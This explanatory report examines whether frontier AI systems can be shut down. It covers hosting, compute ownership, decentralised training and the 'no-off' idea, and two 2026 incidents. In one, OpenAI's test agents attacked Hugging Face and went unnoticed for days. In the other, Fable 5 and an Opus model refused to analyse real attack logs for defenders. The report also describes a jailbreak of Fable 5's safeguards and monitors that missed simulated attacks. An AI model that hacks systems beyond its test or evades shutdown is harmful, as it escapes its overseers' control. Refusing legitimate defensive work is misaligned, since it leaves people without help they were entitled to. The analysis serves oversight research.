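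The paper sets the first term at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. For the third, it uses Epoch's capabilities index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 4.5 points per doubling. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means that each additional point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

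Their estimate of the current figure is 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the uplift was close to zero:

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09

According to the paper, the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening, and the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a true doubling would give only about 4% per point.

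But the 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9% figure. It is based on algorithms improving 3× a year, the lowest of the main estimates. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 9% if algorithms improve 6× a year, and to 7% at 10×. The current figure would be 17% per point if the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last eight points. On the other hand, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than 3× a year, each unit of effort is producing less, which raises the threshold.

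A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. With the paper's numbers, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on, for a total of 2.4%. Anthropic's progress could therefore have roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimates, even if the loop can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

The loop may also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of 100 and can't improve the other, the total only falls by about half. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making inference code faster, and some of that work has limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

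Current models fit this pattern. The paper reports that they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. They have also become better at choosing what to try next. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

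The loop's delays matter as well as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another mathematical model of the loop, in which the outcome depends on how much AI raises research productivity, how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research. A discovery that can only be used in the next large training run has no effect for months, however quickly an AI found it.

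### How earlier forecasts have done

Simple extrapolation has underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. METR's original trend, a doubling about every seven months, would have taken the time horizon from GPT-5's level to a working week in the second half of 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached a working week in September 2026. METR's 89-day doubling time from January, however, implied faster growth than Astra showed.

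Forecasts of hardware growth have been both too low and too high. The record for a data centre was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. At 2.5× a year, the earlier growth rate for leading supercomputers, it would have reached about 630,000 by November 2026, but the actual record was 1.5 million. Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023, which would have meant a 36-fold increase over the next two years if that rate had continued. At the rate measured since 2024, the increase was about sixfold. Epoch's figure of 4× a year for training compute has been more accurate than either of these rates.

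Forecasts based on judgement are harder to score because their deadlines haven't arrived and they concern different events. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey on whether growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without people.

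Clark and the superforecasters could both be right. AI might do every step of the research, but scarce compute and ideas that keep getting harder to find could still prevent progress from tripling in speed. But the superforecasters' 8% now looks low, because METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, already includes a tripling at its upper end. That range covers only one company, though, and measures capabilities instead of effective compute.

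### What 2027 and 2028 would look like

The table starts from a horizon of one 40-hour week in September 2026 and projects its growth in three cases. The steady case keeps METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. In the slowdown case, compute growth halves at the start of 2027 and the doubling time becomes 7.2 months, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies. In the self-sustaining case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a rate chosen only for illustration.

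| Case | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 7 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Steady | 22 weeks | 4 years |
| Self-sustaining | 48 weeks | About 400 years |

The steady and self-sustaining cases differ only about twofold at the end of 2027, and a change of task set could hide that difference. A year later they differ about 90-fold, but by then the tasks in both cases would be too long for METR to time people on them. A one-month horizon would be a more useful milestone because it comes earlier. It should arrive around April 2027 in the steady case and that summer in the slowdown case.

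Identifying the cause requires tracking compute as well as the horizon. If compute growth falls to about 2× a year and the horizon's doubling time lengthens to seven or eight months, AI research depends on compute about as much as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. If compute growth falls and the horizon keeps doubling every four months, something else is sustaining the pace, and the most likely cause would be research done by AI itself. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling would take less time than the last even if compute and research staff stayed the same. Developers could provide an earlier sign by measuring and publishing how much each new model raises their researchers' output, as Cunningham and his co-authors have asked.

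## How widely are frontier models developed and hosted?

Frontier models run on a huge number of machines, but a few companies control most of them. The exceptions are open-weight models and copies that customers run on their own computers. In theory, thousands of strangers could also train a model together over the internet, but the largest attempts by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier training runs.

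### What happens to a request

Suppose a user asks Heron to review a contract. The request first reaches an access gateway, software that checks whether the account is valid and within its usage limits. A load balancer then sends the request to a free copy of the model.

Each copy runs on a group of linked chips. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's models are too large for one chip, so it divides them across tens of chips or more. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Heron's one-terabyte file would need at least 13 of them. Suppose each Heron server has 16. Each chip holds part of the weights, and the chips exchange results for every token they produce. They therefore need very fast connections and usually sit close together. The reply, which any of Heron's thousand copies could have produced, then goes back to the user through the gateway.

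Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation usually go to the same server as the first. In August 2025, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long documents. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to the load balancing. Since a routine change could accidentally misdirect that much traffic, engineers could presumably block all of a model's traffic on purpose.

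### Why there are so many copies

A company needs many copies of a model because each can serve only a limited number of users at once. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and sells Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. It says this gives it enough capacity and geographic reach to serve users worldwide.

Extra copies also protect against breakdowns. If a chip fails, its copy of the model stops, the load balancer sends requests to other copies, and management software starts a replacement. The software only maintains the number of copies its operators have chosen. If Heron's owner sets that number to zero, the software shuts the copies down and doesn't restart them. These backup systems therefore don't prevent a shutdown, though people sometimes cite them as a reason why nobody could turn AI off.

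An accident at OpenAI in December 2024 shows how much a widely spread service can still depend on shared parts. The company had "hundreds of Kubernetes clusters globally", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2024) in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Kubernetes is a program for managing servers. On 11 December, engineers installed new monitoring software that overloaded and disabled the Kubernetes control system in most of OpenAI's large clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that all its services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours.

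On 26 December 2024, a power failure at one of a cloud company's data centres caused more than 90% of requests to ChatGPT and the video generator Sora to fail, according to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024). The interface that lets other companies' programs request text kept working. OpenAI had copies of its databases around the world, but switching to another region required the cloud company's staff to intervene, and ChatGPT took over seven and a half hours to recover fully. The models were probably still running elsewhere, but the products couldn't work without their databases.

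### Who can interrupt the service

Several organisations could stop a hosted model at different points. The times below are rough estimates of how long each would take after deciding to act.

| Who acts | What it can stop | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All copies on servers it operates | Minutes to block requests; perhaps hours to clear every server | Copies operated by cloud companies and private customers |
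| Cloud company | All copies in its own cloud | Minutes to hours | Copies in other clouds |
| Data-centre operator | All machines at one site | Minutes | Copies at other sites |
| Electricity supplier | Outside power to a site or region | Seconds to cut the supply; hours or days until backup fuel runs out | Sites that generate their own power, and other regions |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from a site | Minutes | The model itself, for anyone connected inside the site |

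A model's developer can stop the most copies of it, but cloud companies also sell access to the model through their own services. OpenAI doesn't have operational control over the computers Microsoft uses for this, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch guesses that counting those computers would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%. OpenAI used about half of its own compute for inference in 2025, so Microsoft may have been running about a third of all inference for OpenAI's models.

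OpenAI could still ask Microsoft to stop, and their contract may require Microsoft to agree. But acting through another company can be slower. Anthropic fixed its routing bug on 4 September 2025, but the fix took until 16 September to reach all of its own service and Google's cloud, and until 18 September to reach Amazon's. The companies would presumably move faster in an emergency. Anthropic had reversed another faulty change, which affected only its own service, on the day it identified the problem.

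The organisations in the table aren't always separate companies. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops models and owns the Colossus data centres. It has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so one frontier developer could cut off part of a competitor's computing power.

### Five developers and five large owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers had for research, training and inference. The last column comes mainly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

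| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million | SpaceXAI |

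Together they had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 40% of Epoch's rough estimate of 16 million for all the AI compute then in operation. Most AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as selecting posts for people's social media feeds, running open-weight models or supporting smaller developers' work.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter. These shares don't include chips smuggled into China.

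All five developers in the table belong to American companies. They have the most compute, but that doesn't guarantee the best models. In May 2026, Epoch judged open-weight models such as those from China's DeepSeek to be "not too far behind in quality". So perhaps ten companies are near the frontier, depending on how one defines "near", and nearly all of them are in the United States or China.

### How many sites could run a frontier model?

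Far more data centres have enough hardware to run a frontier model than actually run one. Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centres in late November 2026, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The five largest accounted for 28% of that:

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
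| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

One Heron server uses 27 kilowatts, at about 1,700 watts per H100 including cooling, so all thousand use 27 megawatts. A 50-megawatt site, one of the smaller ones on Epoch's list, could hold the whole fleet. Epoch's list also leaves out many sites. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered had only 44% of the world's AI compute. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Hundreds of sites could probably run at least one copy of Heron if they had the weights.

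Running enough copies for a very popular model is much harder. If OpenAI used half its compute for inference at the end of 2025, it used around 870,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch's estimates, only Colossus 2 and Abilene could each have handled that much alone in November 2026, though the next three sites are close enough that errors in the estimates could change the count. A government that seized one data centre could therefore keep a frontier model running for its own use, but might not be able to serve all the model's existing users.

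The largest known Chinese site is much smaller, though coverage outside the United States is patchy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one eighteenth of Colossus 2, which would be enough to run about 5,000 copies of Heron. If its chips reached Heron's useful speed and worked for nine months, they could perform 7.6 × 10^26 operations, close to the low end of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training run. Huawei's chips may be less efficient in practice, but a site doesn't have to be among the world's largest to train a model on that scale.

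### Copies the developer can't reach

Some customers run models inside private networks. If a private network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet, the developer can't send the model a shutdown command or see how people are using it.

A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly concerned whether Anthropic could control its models after the Pentagon deployed them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, contending that the company was interfering in how the military used its technology. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". *No 'kill switch' to block US military's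 use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it no longer had access to Claude after deployment.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim, because the government was arguing that the company had too much control. But the claim is plausible for any properly isolated network. Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions. A developer could also, in principle, build in an expiry date, but a military customer would have good reason to reject software that might stop working during an operation.

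The Pentagon, or a contractor running its computers, can still switch off those copies, but Anthropic can't. Each private installation therefore adds at least one more organisation that would have to cooperate to stop every copy of a model.

Customers may also be unprepared to stop the AI they use. ITPro reports that when the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The survey wasn't limited to private installations, where the customer's own off switch matters most.

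### Training a model over the internet

*Distributed* training uses several clusters of chips, while *decentralised* training relies on contributions from a community. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse the two. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster but was still in charge of the whole run. In a decentralised run, the machines may belong to hundreds of people who have never met.

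The main technical problem is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and the groups combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home internet connections for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. The model's training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take 5,000 years.

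A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each participant take many training steps alone before sharing the results. Its developers found that taking 500 steps between exchanges cuts the traffic 500-fold and only slightly reduces performance. Participants can also round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes.

These savings make training less efficient, especially with many participants. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a third. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

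Another approach is to divide the model among participants, so that none of them needs enough memory for all the weights. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion weights this way. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines because each machine can generate attempts at a task with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model.

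Epoch concluded in December 2025 that decentralised training at frontier scale was probably technically feasible, but existing networks lacked the compute. The largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Templar, the largest active network Epoch found, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. In 100 days it could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the total used to train GPT-4.

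Decentralised runs have been growing about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch doubts that the faster rate will last that long, because it would require strangers to contribute as much hardware as the richest companies own. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak in 2020, enough to complete a training run about the size of GPT-4's in 100 days. Bitcoin attracted much more hardware by paying for it. Epoch values the Bitcoin network's equipment at around $30 billion, enough to build one gigawatt-scale AI data centre.

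### The No-Off Problem

If decentralised training caught up, the claim that no single switch exists would become much stronger. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a network that both trains and runs a model. Participants would earn part ownership by contributing compute, and each would hold only a piece of the model. Long works at Pluralis, which is trying to build such networks.

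Long accepts that a few people can turn off a model running in ordinary data centres by cutting the power. In his network, the model would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online to hold all its pieces. To stop it, they would have to leave at about the same time, even though each would lose income. A persuasive model might also recruit replacements.

Opponents could join the network and sabotage the training by contributing bad updates. That would work only if the network couldn't check contributions efficiently, and its designers want to make those checks as good as possible. It would also do little against a finished model. Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option, and he calls this the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

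He nevertheless concludes that decentralisation would make frontier AI safer overall, because its training methods and data would be public, many people would share control, and nobody could obtain a complete copy and remove its safeguards. *Position Paper*, a NeurIPS abstract on the same problem, also concludes that decentralisation "reduces rather than increases Frontier Risk".

The conclusion depends on a network that doesn't exist yet. Long acknowledges that no system combines all the properties the network needs, and that developers have no effective way to produce proofs of honest work at frontier scale. He also expects competition between companies to ease because the shared network would have far more compute than any of them. If Epoch is right that decentralised training will stay behind, the companies will keep racing each other, and the world will also have a model that is hard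 to turn off.

Long's main evidence for the network's potential size has also weakened. He compared Bitcoin's average power use in 2022, about 17 gigawatts, with the 0.24 gigawatts used by the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. The ratio was about 70. Colossus 2 has since reached 1.2 gigawatts, which reduces the ratio to 14. Bitcoin's specialised machines also can't train AI models, so whoever builds a new network would have to persuade people to buy different hardware.

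### How many decision-makers?

Nine companies control most of the computing power behind the five largest developers' models, not counting private installations and downloaded weights. Five are the developers or their parent companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), and four are suppliers (Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave). The seven other than OpenAI and Anthropic own large numbers of chips, and together they could cut off most of this computing power even if those two objected.

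This count is approximate, because Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding suppliers. It also leaves out Chinese developers. But control is much less distributed than the machines are. All nine companies are American, and stopping one closed model usually requires action by its developer, two or three cloud companies, and any customers with private copies.

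## What happened when frontier systems were stopped in 2026?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, less than five hours after the US government ordered it to restrict them. In July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its AI agents had attacked another company. So a developer can shut down a hosted model within hours, but may take much longer to discover a reason to do so.

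Dealing with a dangerous system takes time because someone has to notice the problem, decide to act, stop the system and replace the service for people who relied on it. Without a replacement, a government might hesitate to shut down a model that important services can't work without.

### From launch to order in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

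On Thursday night, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, could presumably have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own cloud, but it was still offering the model there on Friday evening.

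The government took less than a day to decide. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

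The figure of 90 minutes' notice, often repeated in press reports, comes from a phone call earlier that day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A source familiar with Anthropic, possibly the same person, gave Fortune (2026) the same figure. An official told Axios that the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

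Anthropic doesn't mention the 90-minute deadline in either of its public statements. Only the letter led to a shutdown. If the account of the deadline is accurate, it passed at 2:30 pm and Fable 5 kept running for another seven and a half hours.

Such a quick decision left little time to work out how serious the problem was. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

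Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside experts also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Officials disagreed, saying the government had run its own tests and other models hadn't reached the level of Mythos. If Anthropic's tests are right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, because they could still use other models to find the same vulnerabilities.

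### The evening of 12 June

Public records show when the models went offline. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute until it stopped responding. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has a copy of Amazon's notice to its cloud customers. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and IsDown (2026) give the times of Anthropic's notices.

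| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Willison's script gets an answer from Fable 5 |
| 9:59 pm | The next message fails |

Anthropic cut off Willison's access 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the letter. His log covers only one account, but Axios also reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

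The engineers may have needed much less time than that. After the letter arrived, Amodei called Lutnick back, and Anthropic's officials tried to convince the government that the problem was minor. The status notice appeared only 69 minutes before Willison's access ended. Anthropic said in it that the models were already suspended, but Willison still had access, so a company's announcement isn't proof that a model has stopped.

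Cloud companies acted much faster than they had during Anthropic's routing bug in 2025. Amazon published its notice half an hour before Willison lost access through Anthropic. The State of AI, a secondary source, reports that Microsoft's services also cut off the models. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed Fable 5 from its Copilot programming assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026).

The shutdown therefore required several companies to act, but they didn't each have to decide separately. Amazon revoked access because Anthropic asked it to. Although Fable 5 had copies in many data centres, as the switch claim would suggest, one company withdrew it from customers in an evening.

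Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But this was a shutdown rather than a recall. Anthropic must have kept the weights, since it had both models running again a day after the government lifted the controls.

The shutdown didn't test whether people can stop a system that tries to evade them. Fable 5 answered requests on servers whose owners cooperated, and nobody reported that it tried to keep running.

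### A narrow order that affected everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. American citizens could legally have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government may have intended for the models to go offline. According to a US official quoted by Axios, Amodei told Lutnick that the letter effectively meant taking them offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

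American organisations employ foreign nationals too, so limiting access to those organisations wouldn't have solved the problem. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

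A list was practical for Mythos 5 because Anthropic already knew its few customers. Fable 5 was available to the public, so Anthropic would have needed a way to check the nationality of a huge number of people. A developer can block a model for everyone without knowing who its users are, but a selective ban requires identity checks set up before an emergency.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. A US official said that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's main AI testing body) told the company its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of several agencies gradually approved them.

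Anthropic gives a more flattering account, saying the testing body's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials want closed. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

Some pages wrongly date Fable 5's return to 18 or 19 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had also reported this, but published a correction after finding no evidence for it. On 22 June, Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

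Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick's letter of 26 June. In a statement quoted by DW, Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had promised to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that the model was working on Bedrock on 1 July. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post copied by TraeAI.

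Fable 5 went offline late on 12 June and was back by midday on 1 July, so customers were without it for a little over 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the length of the suspension as two weeks. Axios gives it as 20 days, which is right if the first and last dates both count as full days.

The model was slightly less convenient after it returned because the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Customers approved in June to use Mythos 5 also had no guarantee of keeping access, since Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

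### Finding a substitute

Most Fable 5 customers had a substitute immediately. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, stayed available, and customers could also use other companies' models. But sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, according to The State of AI.

The State of AI also reports that new requests went to a weaker model, but this switch wasn't automatic everywhere. When Willison's script lost access, it received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. A person can do that in seconds, but an automated program might keep failing until someone changed its settings, unless its harness already had a fallback model.

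Moving so many users to Opus 4.8 at once could also have overloaded it. Anthropic's status page reported errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes another problem on 17 June, when paying users saw overload messages for about 1.7 hours.

These errors don't show that the shutdown caused an overload. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar 43-minute problem on 6 June, before Fable 5 came out.

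This was also an unusually easy test of how much customers depended on a frontier model, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few customers could have built their work around it. If the government had ordered Anthropic to stop Opus 4.8 and its older models as well, customers would have had to move to another company. They might have needed to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and negotiate new contracts, while competitors found enough chips to serve them.

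Some customers lost capabilities they couldn't easily replace. Axios reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so Opus 4.8 may not have been an adequate replacement for it in defensive security work. That would help explain why organisations that protect critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back, although they were probably also the easiest users for the government to approve.

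Foreign customers had an extra reason to worry, because another country's government had cut them off without warning. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the episode could discourage foreign governments and companies from relying on American AI. If they respond by running open-weight models on their own computers, future shutdowns will affect fewer of the world's AI systems.

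The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers who wanted to replace Fable 5 with a competitor's newer model therefore had fewer choices.

The US government had tried to end its own use of Claude earlier in the year. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation required the military to stop as well and barred contractors from using the models for government contracts. These orders applied to customers rather than to Anthropic, which could keep serving everyone else.

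### Nine days to identify the attacker

In July, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The problem in this case was noticing what the agents had done.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous AI agents |
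| 19 July | OpenAI finds an attack on its own systems and begins revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents also attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement |

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It made the connection four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

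Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Hugging Face could protect its own systems by revoking the credentials, but it couldn't stop the agents on OpenAI's computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were still active on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

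OpenAI said in its technical report that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months before it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Counting from then, OpenAI took more than two months to notice the problem instead of nine days, although a warning sign is much easier to recognise afterwards.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

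People who rely on a hosted model can also be unable to use it for a particular task while it is online. Fable 5 was online when Hugging Face was responding to the attack. The company tried to use it and an earlier Opus model to analyse the attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

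Putting the two episodes side by side shows how different the delays were:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | About two days from launch to Amazon's warning | Eight days to find the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nine to connect it to Hugging Face |
| Time to decide | Less than a day | OpenAI began to respond on the day it found the attack |
| Time to stop | 4 hours 38 minutes | OpenAI began revoking credentials on 19 July |
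| Time to replace | Almost none for most users; 18 days to get the same model back | No customers used the test agents |

Even an instant kill switch would have stopped OpenAI's agents at least eight days late, because OpenAI didn't know during that time that it needed to stop them.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded by setting time limits for its staff. According to TechSpot, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If responders can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. Even if both limits are met, an agent could continue for up to an hour after the first detection. OpenAI described the 30-minute check in a letter to 31 members of Congress on 2 September, according to the commentator Goryachev.

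The monitoring is mandatory when OpenAI trains or tests models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It also applies whenever anyone uses GPT-6 Astra with tools.

The rule is probably most useful when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real, because staff need evidence that the alarm was false before they can let the agent continue. Without the rule, an agent may keep running while staff investigate.

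This could become expensive if the monitors often raise false alarms. Suppose they raise 20 a day while Heron's successor is in training, and staff clear all but 5% of them in time. The company would have to pause something once a day on average. It might be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive, or staff might start routinely dismissing alarms too quickly.

The 30-minute limits also shorten only the time after software detects something. In its own test, Anthropic's monitors completely missed half of the simulated attacks. If OpenAI's monitors missed an attack, no alert would go out and the agent could continue for days.

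### Pausing development

OpenAI also stopped some of its development work. In August, TechSpot reported that some of the suspended activities had resumed under tighter controls, but many involving Astra remained on hold. These could restart only after meeting new requirements, including isolation from other networks, fewer privileges for agents, better security logs and automated simulations of attacks.

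According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the pause in training lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning that prepared the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It released Astra in September, so the new requirements delayed the model's release only briefly.

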